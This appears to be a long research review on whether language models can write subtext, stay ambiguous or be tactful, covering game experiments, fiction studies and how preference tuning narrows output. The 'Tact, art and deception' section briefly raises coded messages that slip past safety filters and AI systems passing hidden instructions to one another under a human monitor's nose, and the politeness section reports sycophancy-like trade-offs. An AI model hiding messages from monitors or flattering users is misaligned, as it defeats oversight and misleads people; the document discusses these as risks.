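GPT-5 did best across 20 fictional settings, averaging 2.2 successes in ten attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.85. The models usually failed by making the message too explicit, much as models tend to explain a story's theme.

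Even the 22% may overstate GPT-5's skill at storytelling. In the few games where it did well, it had switched from stories to texts such as neutral manuals. The inquisitor found them harmless, while the critic read them as a parody of the state. This could be a clever use of a dull form, or the critic may have found a meaning the text barely supported. A control author told to write only about the approved topic still averaged 0.4 successes, so the critic sometimes saw dissent where none was intended.

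The readers' expectations mattered as much as the wording. When the inquisitor's profile described the author as disloyal, GPT-5 never succeeded. Ahuja and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked models to interpret allegories of 27 historical events. GPT-5 identified the event 45% of the time when playing a "deep reader", and 57% when it also saw an author's name typical of the culture concerned. It reached 93% when asked to read as a historian, even without a name. The allegories were machine-written and not meant to be very subtle, but the experiment shows that subtext is hard to write because some readers see it much more easily than others.

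### The same cards, with people for comparison

Gur-Arieh and colleagues mainly discuss ambiguity collapse, the loss of legitimate readings, when models interpret disputed words. Kommers and colleagues looked for it in what models write. These are different failures, because a model could interpret an ambiguous contract badly and still write good riddles.

To compare models with people, Kommers and colleagues took 350 rounds from an archive of *Dixit* games played online between 2012 and 2021. Each round had five cards and four guessers. Six open-weight models with 9 to 35 billion parameters wrote clues for the cards that human storytellers had played, without seeing the other four cards. Each model wrote one clue per card under each of two prompts, for a total of 4,200 clues. The minimal prompt gave the rules and a length of three to six words. The social prompt added instructions to consider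 how the other players would interpret the clue, prefer figurative language, and aim for exactly two of the four guessers to find the card.

Five of the researchers rated 150 of the clues without knowing which came from people. They gave a clue 1 if it was too vague, 2 if it was well calibrated and 3 if it was too specific. Human clues averaged 1.93, and clues from two models under the social prompt averaged 2.39. Almost all of that gap came from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which averaged 2.75. Google's Gemma 3 averaged 2.01, which was statistically indistinguishable from the human average.

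Two Gemini models then rated the full set of clues, after a check that they agreed with the human panel about as well as its individual members did. They also tried to pick the right card:

| Author of the clue | Score, minimal prompt | Score, social prompt | Card found, minimal | Card found, social |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.96 | 2.21 | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.87 | 2.42 | 99% | 92% |
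| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.86 | 2.43 | 99% | 95% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 2.70 | 2.38 | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi-VL | 2.52 | 2.21 | 83% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.43 | 2.07 | 97% | 87% |

Human clues scored 2.01, and the raters found the card 34% of the time. Under the minimal prompt, the raters judged 93% of GLM's clues and 28% of Gemma's too specific, compared with 2% of the human clues.

The social prompt improved every model's score. For the card with the woman in a long cloak, Qwen3.5's clue changed from "Girl in green coat in snow" to "Cold winds of change are coming". Because the prompt contained several instructions, the experiment can't show which one helped. Figurative language alone wasn't enough to prevent overly specific clues. Under the social prompt, GLM's clues were more figurative than people's, but 12% were still too specific.

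Gemma came close to people on the rating scale, and 98% of its social-prompt clues were judged well calibrated. Its card-finding results were worse. If four guessers each had an independent 87% chance of finding Gemma's card, all four would find it 57% of the time, and the storyteller would score nothing in those rounds. Apparently, a clue can seem open to interpretation and still lead most readers to the same card. The human figure of 34% may be unusually low, though, because the two raters could have missed references that the original players understood.

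People and models differed most clearly in their use of cultural references. A reference divides an audience into those who recognise it and those who don't. Of the human clues, 43% relied on some cultural knowledge, compared with about 4% of the models' clues, and the social prompt didn't change this. For a card that GLM described as "A white figure in a stormy field", the human storyteller wrote "Christina Rossetti", the name of a Victorian poet, and one player in four found the card. With the social prompt, GLM offered "The ghost of a forgotten dream".

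Each model's clues also resembled one another more than people's did. Across twelve surface features, including length, concreteness and the share of nouns, they were 1.4 to 2.1 times as tightly clustered as the human clues, though some of this reflects the limit of three to six words. Different models clustered in different places, so they had several narrow styles instead of a common one.

The human storytellers had an advantage because they chose which card to play, often with a clue already in mind, whereas the models were given a card to write about. Kommers and colleagues expect larger models to do better. But in the games run by Ahuja and colleagues, Gemma 3 wrote fewer obvious clues than GPT-5, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily write subtler clues.

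### A secret and a spy

In the game *The Chameleon*, a clue can be too vague or too plain. All the players see a list of words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which one is the secret word. Each player says one word related to it, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if they vote for the wrong player, or if they vote correctly but the chameleon guesses the secret word. The others must therefore say enough to recognise one another without giving the word away.

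In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had models play a game in which three players know which of 16 listed words is the secret one and a fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each pairing of models played 100 games. Three copies of GPT-5 lost every game to a GPT-5 chameleon. They caught it 64% of the time, but it then always guessed the word. Five other models won between 2% and 11% of games against a chameleon that was a copy of themselves.

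These results are worse than the players could have achieved by ignoring the secret. If they all said something uninformative and voted for the same player, they would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time, and it would then guess wrongly 15 times in 16:

1/4 × 15/16 = 23%

The models revealed too much. In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the chameleon, the player who isn't told the secret, could name it about 85% of the time from the first informed player's word alone.

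A gradual strategy can do better than saying nothing useful. With four players and 15 possible words, suppose the players agree on a code in which the first response narrows the list to 12 words, the second to 9, the third to 6 and the last to 3. The chameleon has to narrow the list without knowing which word to keep. If it eliminates the secret word, the others know who it is, and even then it has to choose among the three words it eliminated. With N players and l words left at the end, Karabag and colleagues prove that the group wins with a probability of at least

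(ln(N + 1) + 0.4)/N × (l − 1)/l

For four players and three remaining words, the formula gives about 33%. That would be an unfair target for the models, which had no chance to agree on a code, but the formula shows that partial disclosure can work better than full disclosure or none.

Telling models to be cryptic barely helped. Llama 3.1 70B went from winning 6% of games to 7%. The researchers then found a pattern of activity inside the model that varied with how much they had told it to reveal. When they directly strengthened the "conceal" end of that pattern, a caught chameleon guessed the word 48% of the time, down from 86%, and the group's wins rose to 11%. However, the players caught the chameleon only 21% of the time, down from 44%. The same method raised Qwen3 32B's wins from 11% to 18% without lowering the catch rate. With only 100 games in each condition, the changes in wins could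 be due to chance, but they suggest that the models can conceal more than they do by default.

### Honest, kind and well thought of

A message can also have several aims for a single reader. Suppose Bob recites a terrible poem and asks Ann what she thought. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, describe her choice as a compromise between informing Bob, being kind to him and making a good impression. They give each possible reply a total value:

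U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pres · U_pres − C

U_inf is higher when Bob is more likely to work out Ann's true opinion. U_soc is the average rating he would infer for the poem, on the assumption that a higher rating makes him happier. U_pres is higher when Bob is more likely to see Ann as having the mix of honesty and kindness she wants to project. The ω terms weight the three goals, and C is a small penalty for longer phrases. Ann is more likely to choose replies with a higher total.

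| Ann's reply | What Bob learns about the poem | What Bob learns about Ann |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It was terrible" | exactly what she thinks | honest, but not very kind |
| "It was amazing" | little, if he suspects flattery | possibly just being nice |
| "It wasn't terrible" | something imprecise | probably trying to be both |

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people, who chose "It was" or "It wasn't" and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the poem was bad and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, people often chose a phrase with "wasn't", such as "It wasn't terrible". Only the version with all three goals reproduced this strong preference, and it explained the choices at least 50,000 times better than any simpler version. For these speakers, the fitted weights were 0.36 for information, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for self-presentation. The three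 goals use different units, so the weights aren't literal shares of a person's motives.

Yoon and colleagues argue that people can be politely indirect without a conflict of interest, unlike in the veiled bribe that Pinker and colleagues analysed. Ann is hiding only how much she disliked Bob's poem, and she may care more about his feelings because he is a friend.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, fitted the same equation to language models' choices among the eight phrases, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with and without reasoning. They focused on φ, the balance that a speaker tries to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. Reasoning raised φ by about 0.2, which made the models seem more intent on being frank. Telling the models to make the listener feel good lowered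 φ sharply, and by much more than the same goal did in people. In that condition, the models gave great weight to appearing kind but little to informing the listener or to the listener's feelings, a combination that the researchers associate with sycophancy.

### What changed during preference tuning

The experiments with *Dixit*, *Wavelength* and *The Chameleon* tested only finished models, not base models, so they can't show that preference tuning made the models literal. *The Chameleon* needs only text, so researchers could run it on Olmo 3's public checkpoints, though the base model would probably need example games to follow the rules.

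Murthy and colleagues followed models through preference tuning. They started with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's set of human choices. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset's preferred answers (SFT), then tuned each combination with DPO and, separately, with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. They tested checkpoints throughout all eight training runs.

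Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on informing the listener, while training on Anthropic's data led to more weight on the listener's feelings. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. With PPO, φ ended up near 0.7 in all four runs, and with DPO, Qwen's φ rose almost to 1. Estimates of φ for people ranged from 0.36 to 0.49, but the experimenters had given them explicit goals, so the comparison is rough.

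This is evidence that preference tuning can change how a model balances honesty and kindness, and that the direction depends partly on whose preferences it learns. It doesn't support the idea that such tuning always replaces tact with bluntness. Qwen and Llama also differed throughout training, which the researchers attribute to the base models and their pretraining. But the experiment started from instruction-tuned models, so it can't show what the base models would have chosen, and the differences could have come from instruction tuning instead.

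Picking one of eight phrases is also much easier than writing a tactful reply. Zhao's *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* tested people and models on both kinds of task and found that models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced key effects from research on politeness. Murthy's results for two small models may therefore not apply to the much larger ones most people use.

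### Tact, art and deception

Developers may have good reasons not to make models better at hinting. Ahuja and colleagues support testing for subtext but strongly oppose training models to use it. A message that only its intended readers understand may be a private joke or a coded instruction, and both satisfy the rule S = A when they succeed. Such a message could get past a safety filter or let one AI system pass information to another without a human noticing.

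The difference is whether the people who don't understand are deceived. A *Dixit* player who misses a clue has agreed to play a guessing game, and a reader who finds two meanings in a novel doesn't come to believe anything false about the world. But two AI systems deceive a human monitor when they exchange instructions in what looks to the monitor like harmless small talk. People can also conceal information without lying. In *The Chameleon*, a player who says something misleading about the secret word risks looking like the chameleon, so the best clues are relevant and incomplete.

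A tactful, indirect reply can be honest or dishonest. If Ann thinks Bob's poem was terrible, "It was amazing" is a white lie. "It wasn't amazing" is true, though it leaves Bob to wonder how bad the poem was. "It wasn't terrible" sounds just as diplomatic, but it contradicts her opinion if he takes it literally, so whether it deceives him depends on whether he recognises it as a polite convention. A rule against vague wording would therefore prohibit some kind, truthful replies along with the evasive ones.

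Developers' published principles are clearer about deception than about such cases. According to *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic describes its Claude models as trained to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" and trains them against a "constitution" of behavioural principles. A commitment to honesty counts against the white lie, but choosing between the two understatements requires interpreting that commitment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that broad principles leave such choices to the model. They cite research in which several models applied Anthropic's constitutional rules to the same scenarios and disagreed about what counted as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of them. In their view, some of that disagreement reflects reasonable moral differences, and rewriting the rules until every model agreed would only hide it.

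OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits using them for manipulation and requires them to respect both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. Many of its other rules are defaults that context can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the default against swearing. By the same reasoning, a request for a riddle or an ambiguous poem should override a preference for plain statements. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document, so it is better evidence of the company's aims than of how ChatGPT writes.

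A user's permission isn't always enough to justify an ambiguous message, because someone else will often read it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the slogan "we are the 99%" as an example of useful ambiguity, since it let people angry about debt, housing or wages protest together. A model that insisted on defining the slogan could break up the coalition. But a candidate could ask for equally ambiguous wording so that each group of voters believes in a different promise, and the request might look almost the same.

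## Fiction that leaves meaning unstated

Fiction is a useful test of whether models can leave meaning unstated, because readers expect to work out themes and motives, and an explanation that would improve a tax guide can spoil a story. Elkins (2026), in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, argues that plot events should be surprising when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards, so later events have to change the meaning of earlier details. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen plants signs that Wickham is evasive, but their importance becomes clear only when Darcy's letter arrives, an effect that would be lost if the narrator explained them earlier.

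Writers often complain that models state a story's meaning outright. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a Google DeepMind writing tool, lists a lack of subtext and "overly moralistic and predictable endings" among the concerns writers raised in earlier research.

### Six stories from one premise

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared model fiction with 10,272 published short stories from a collection of books. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a prompt capturing the premise of each story, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 wrote their own stories from the prompts. Including the originals, the collection contained more than 61,000 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

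GPT-5.1 turned 600 of the stories into outlines, including their characters, plot and timeline. It compared the six versions of each premise and proposed questions that might distinguish them, such as whether the narrator comments explicitly on the theme. Removing duplicates left 304 questions with fixed answer options, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story. On a sample of 12 stories, Gemini agreed with each of two human annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other.

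| Feature of the story | Human | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrator comments explicitly on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters use dialogue for philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's own choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Mainly bodily sensations and metaphors convey emotion | 38% | 81% |
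| Mainly explicit labels convey emotion | 29% | 8% |

These gaps are larger than most because they come from a small set of features that Russell and colleagues chose for reliably separating people from models. Human narrators also state the theme in about half of the stories, so the difference is one of degree.

The models weren't more explicit about everything, since they seldom named an emotion and instead described a tightening chest or a cold sweat. That follows the usual advice to show and not tell, but it doesn't necessarily create subtext, because a character with a tight chest and a cold sweat is plainly afraid.

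Some of the gap may come from the prompts. Gemini's instructions were to convey each story's "distinctive essence / theme / style", and in one resulting prompt, events were to end up "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model given the theme may be more likely to repeat it than the original writers, who had no such summary, and a prompt of at most 120 words has little room for subplots. Length may matter too, since Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi wrote about 3,000 words on average, roughly half the length of the originals. But a classifier that used only narrative features, not stylistic ones, separated human stories from model stories just as well when the lengths matched.

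The habits also affect how stories are built, beyond the repeated names and lighthouses that Hamilton and Mimno counted. Russell and colleagues had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and redundant explanation. The edits barely changed the stories' structure, and the classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 out of 100.

The comparison shows that finished assistants from five companies all tend to explain themes and write tidy plots, but it doesn't show which training stage produced this tendency. Researchers could investigate that by answering the same 304 questions about stories from successive checkpoints of one model, though it may be easier to have a base model continue a story than write one on request.

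### Endings from four checkpoints

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used continuations in this way but measured different things. They cut human stories off at 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of their length and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model each write five endings from every cut. Of the stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

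Their first measure is how unevenly a story moves from subject to subject. They turned each sentence into an embedding and measured the distance d from one sentence to the next. Then

unevenness = standard deviation of d / average of d

If every step is the same size, the unevenness is zero. Steps of 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.2 have an average of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and dividing the standard deviation by the average gives an unevenness of about 0.09. A story that describes breakfast at length and then skips ten years scores higher than one that moves a similar amount with every sentence.

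| Source | Human ending | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The New Yorker* | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Workshops | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| StoryStar | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

For *The New Yorker*, the base model was 8% below the human level, and the gap grew to 15% after SFT and about 22% after DPO. RLVR made no further difference. For the workshop stories, the entire drop occurred during SFT, so the effect of preference tuning depended on which text the model was continuing.

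The tuned model's average step was slightly larger than the human one, so the model wasn't simply moving more slowly. When the researchers shuffled the sentences within each *New Yorker* ending, unevenness fell by 0.023 in the human endings but by only 0.005 in the final model's. Most of the difference between them therefore came from how the human writers had arranged their sentences.

The second measure used a classifier to label the main emotion in each sentence. These are the shares for *The New Yorker*:

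| Emotion | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict, such as anger or disapproval | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |

The base model's endings were far more heated than the originals. SFT removed most of the conflict, and DPO roughly halved the surprise and curiosity. Li and colleagues point out that the final model's endings were much calmer than professionally edited fiction, which suggests that training toned them down more than a good editor would.

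A neutrally worded sentence can carry a lot of feeling. "She set two places at the table" could be the saddest line in a story about a widow, but a classifier that scores one sentence at a time would probably label it neutral. The measure therefore can't distinguish flat writing from understatement.

The third measure compared styles, with values near zero meaning that two sets of texts are almost indistinguishable. Human endings from different sources were up to 0.61 apart. The final model's endings were at most 0.01 apart, even though it was told to keep each story's tone and style. It finished *New Yorker* stories and amateur stories in nearly the same style, which was closer to that of the workshop and StoryStar writers.

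The clearest evidence about preference tuning comes from comparing the five endings that each checkpoint wrote for the same opening. The variance in their style fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT, and to 37% after DPO. The two tuned checkpoints had the same prompt and settings and wrote endings of similar length, so DPO probably caused the second, much larger fall. The endings became less varied, but this doesn't show that individual endings lost subtext.

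### How much the prompt explains

The base model received only the unfinished story, while the tuned models also received an instruction to continue it. Li and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by giving the base model the instruction as ordinary text. On *New Yorker* stories, its unevenness rose from 0.093 to 0.100, almost the human figure of 0.101 in that comparison. The early 8% gap may therefore have come more from the prompt than from the base model, and nearly all the flattening came from SFT and DPO.

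The control gives the opposite result for style. Adding the instruction cut the stylistic variance between the base model's *New Yorker* endings from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times. SFT lowered it to 0.52 and DPO to 0.34. Most of SFT's apparent effect on style therefore came from the prompt, although this wasn't true for the other two sources.

Some of the base model's variety may also have been garbled text. The researchers used a setting that makes word choice unusually random, and the base model's *New Yorker* endings averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the originals.

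Only the OLMo model had checkpoints for every stage. In three other families, the finished model's endings were less emotionally charged and moved more evenly than the base model's for all three sources. The results for style were mixed, and Llama's endings became more varied for two sources. The team didn't vary the training data or the rewards, so the experiment can't show what in SFT or DPO caused the flattening. Elkins hypothesizes that preference tuning may discourage conflict and that instruction tuning may reward literal compliance.

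Unevenness and explicitness are also different properties. A story can move at a steady pace and never state its theme, or leap between decades and end with a moral. Li and colleagues compared checkpoints but didn't measure explicitness. Russell and colleagues did measure it, but not across checkpoints, so neither experiment shows that preference tuning makes narrators explain more.

A smaller comparison gives SFT the main role in making stories predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini, whose model judges showed little growth in taste for predictable fiction, also used the same checkpoints as writers. They measured how surprising each very short story was, token by token, to a base model from the other family:

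| Family | Change from base after SFT | Change from base after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 | −9.2% | −7.0% |
| Zephyr | −24.9% | −24.0% |

DPO didn't make the stories more predictable to an outside model, but it did make them more predictable to each family's own final model. Preference tuning therefore seems to have strengthened each family's own habits without making the stories more conventional in general.

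### Readers may like the flatter version

A model with a narrower range can still write stories that people prefer. A model judge preferred the final Olmo 3 models to the base model on open-ended tasks. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reports four poetry contests judged by people. The base model wrote the poem judged most original in all four, but its poems had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. People's preferences correlated with how pleasant a poem was (0.34) and hardly at all with its originality (−0.08). The base model still wrote the poem people liked most in one of the four contests.

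Expert readers can have quite different tastes. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. They all worked from the same brief, which included 20 samples of the author's work and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

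The experts strongly preferred the human passages for both style and quality, while the general readers had no clear preference on style and rated the models' passages higher for quality. In a closely related experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found that experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time. If the people who supply preference data share the general readers' tastes, preference tuning could teach a model to write prose that experts dislike. The experts were partly reacting to clichés, so that prose wouldn't necessarily state its theme.

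Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. This was a form of SFT in which the model learned to turn a description of a passage into the author's actual words. The results reversed the experts' verdict:

| Readers | Chose the model's passage for style | Chose the model's passage for quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 74% | 58% |
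| General readers | 80% | 70% |

An AI detector flagged 97% of the earlier model passages but only 3% of these. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author.

GPT-4o had already been trained as an assistant, but fairly inexpensive further training in imitation could undo enough of whatever that had done to its prose to satisfy experts. This is reason to doubt that post-training permanently destroys a model's range.

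The test provides less evidence about unstated meaning, because the brief specified what would happen and 450 words leave little room to plant a clue and change its significance later. The edited Gemini stories also show that better sentences don't guarantee a less tidy plot. A model fine-tuned on one author might imitate that author's prose perfectly for a page and still have the narrator explain the moral at the end.

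## Prompts and training methods that restore range

A tuned model that tells the same story every time may still be able to tell others, or training may have removed that ability. A user can bring out an ability the model still has with a better prompt, but a developer has to retrain the model to restore one it has lost. Trying to widen a model's range can therefore also help show which of the two happened.

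### Taking the other side when told to

In October 2026, Dierking and colleagues published an experiment that separates two effects of training. The first is default collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one. The second is steerability loss, in which the model becomes worse at taking another perspective when told to. A model can have one without the other. For example, an assistant that suggests meat recipes by default may still switch to vegan ones when a user mentions being vegan.

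The researchers used 2,953 everyday questions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value. For example, a traveller can plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, depending on how comfortable they are with uncertainty. For each of six values, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each side. They tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, two topics they had left out of training. A question counted as steerable only if the model took each side when told to.

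These are the averages for Llama 3.1:

| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Took either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised which answer fitted which side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default shifted almost completely early in the first pass through the data, and steerability kept falling as training went on. DPO had similar effects on GPT-4.1 mini. The default collapsed at every penalty weight (β) the researchers tried, but steerability depended on the weight. It stayed above 80% when β was 2 and fell below 25% when β was 0.05, which is within the range developers typically use.

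Default collapse didn't require unanimous preferences. In the RLHF runs with the weakest penalty, the rate was essentially the same with a quarter of the preferences reversed (93%) as with unanimous preferences (92%). Even a 55:45 split led the models to choose the majority's side on 70% of questions.

### "Can't" or "won't"

A model that does not follow an instruction to take the other side may be unable to identify which answer expresses that side, or it may identify the answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To tell the two apart, they showed the model a question, two answers and a description of one side, then asked which answer matched the description. The model also failed this test on most of the questions where it had not followed the instruction, so "can't" failures were much more common than "won't" failures.

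The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, with the correct answers supplied. Although they never trained the models to take a side when told to, steerability rose from almost zero to 95%. The models still chose the trained side by default 90% of the time, so a developer could apparently keep a strong default and restore flexibility separately.

The repair may partly train the model for the test, since the recognition and steering prompts had almost the same wording. Steerability also ended up higher than before any training. The difference was larger in a version with political survey questions, where steerability fell from 46% to 31% during one-sided training and then rose to 66% after the repair. Training that only restored a lost ability probably wouldn't raise steerability so far above its starting level.

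When the models wrote freely, they could still lean towards a position they almost never picked from a list, so "can't" is also too strong here. A judge rated how well Llama argued for the side it was told to take, on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 was full agreement. For the side that training had opposed, the score fell from 6.28 to 5.12. All the training had used multiple-choice questions, and it weakened the models' ability to take that side most in that format.

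This experiment tested values, and its numbers don't apply to style. Writing a sly farewell card is more like the free-text task, where the loss was much smaller. The training also pushed towards one side on every question, whereas ordinary preference data covers thousands of purposes and may favour plain prose for some and playful prose for others. SFT caused the collapse as readily as preference tuning did, so the result isn't evidence that raters' choices in particular are to blame.

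Researchers could apply the same method to ambiguity by training a model to prefer plain messages, then asking it both to write a message with two meanings and to pick which of two messages has a second meaning. If it failed at both, recognition training would be worth trying. The closest evidence so far comes from party games and is mixed. Telling models to be cryptic barely helped in *The Chameleon*, but the social prompt in *Dixit* improved every model's clues.

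### Five answers and their probabilities

Verbalized Sampling, the prompting method that Zhang and colleagues introduced alongside their theory of typicality bias, needs no training. The prompt contains instructions to generate five possible responses to each request, write a probability next to each one, and sample at random from either the full range of responses or only the unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10. The user's request, such as "Write a short story about a bear", stays the same.

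Zhang and colleagues argue that each kind of request has its own most typical response. If someone asks for a joke about coffee, it is the most typical coffee joke. If someone asks for five jokes with their probabilities, it is a spread of jokes, which they argue resembles what the model learned in pretraining. They checked this by asking models to name a US state. With an ordinary prompt, models kept naming California and Texas. When asked for states with their probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

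Verbalized Sampling can make a model's stories much more varied. Asked to continue from "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did, measured by embeddings. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

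| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. A model with its previous four jokes in context can avoid repeating them, whether or not it assigns them probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities. When GPT-4o gave up to 50 answers to simple questions, it covered 89.8% of the possible answers with a plain request for a list and 84.3% with a request that included probabilities. With the instructions in the system prompt instead, the figures were 68.1% and 68.6%, so the position of the instructions mattered more for GPT-4o than the probabilities. A small Llama model, however, did better with probabilities in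 both positions, slightly in one and clearly in the other.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on poem writing, using successive checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout post-training, and after DPO it was two-thirds of the base model's score.

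These results are some of the best evidence that preference tuning hides range more than it destroys it. DPO halved the variety in responses to an ordinary request but barely reduced the variety that a different prompt could produce. The variety that no prompt recovered was already gone by the end of SFT. Some of it may not have been worth keeping, because a base model's poems can differ by being incoherent.

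In the original tests, the standard version of Verbalized Sampling lowered the quality of individual answers, though less in larger models. A version that had the model reason first improved quality in the larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller models from the same companies.

### What else a finished model can still do

Even the chat template, which uses markers to show who is speaking, can narrow a model's answers. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that these markers made answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at a high temperature, and that minimal formatting gave the most variety. Developers can't just drop the template, because models do worse on maths and on precise instructions when the format differs from the one used in training.

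Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to write it a short hint for each request. They rewarded hints that led to good answers that differed from the usual ones and from each other. Although they trained the hint writer with only one small model, Qwen3-8B, its hints also worked on four commercial models, which gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers with slightly better quality. Those models' weights hadn't changed, so they must already have been able to write the answers. But the hints varied too, so some of the new ideas may have come from the hint writer.

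Prompting alone seems unable to restore some of the range. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes replacing some of a tuned model's layers with the corresponding layers from before post-training. On questions with many correct answers, this increased variety in three model families while keeping precision high. The restored models also gave more varied answers than ordinary tuned models when both used Verbalized Sampling, so the prompt alone had not recovered all the variety the pretrained layers could supply.

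### Separate weights for variety and familiarity

In a method they call Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues weight the KL penalty's pull towards variety separately from its pull towards the starting model. With w as the weight on variety, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] + w · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the model's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is large when the model writes things that the starting model would rarely write. The best possible model is then

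π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/w) · exp(r(x, y)/w)

Setting w equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. Raters split 55:45 between the two endings of the letter, but ordinary tuning with β at 0.1 makes the model write the first ending 88% of the time. Raising w to 0.2 lowers that to 73%, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 55%, which matches the raters' split.

The formula also shows why too much variety damages quality. Suppose the starting model makes a garbled ending 1,000 times less likely than a sensible one. With β at 0.1 and w at 1, that factor shrinks to about 2, and only a low score from the reward model keeps the garbled ending rare.

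Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way and compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures, and their method gave a better trade-off than DPO at a raised temperature in all nine pairings. Quality still fell eventually, but the answers never became mostly nonsense. On the hardest school maths problems, the method solved 10% more than DPO within 128 attempts, but DPO did best on easy and medium ones.

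### Equal chances for every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward and leave the penalty alone. Their method, MARA, sets a threshold for a good answer and finds z, the good answer that the starting model was most likely to give. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

MARA adds a bonus to the reward for a good answer, and the bonus is larger the less likely that answer was at the start. In the formula for the best possible model, the bonus exactly cancels the starting probability, so all good answers end up equally likely. If a model starts out using one valid method six times as often as another, the target under ordinary RLVR keeps that ratio. With β at 0.1, MARA adds about 0.18 to the reward for the rarer method, which makes the target ratio one to one.

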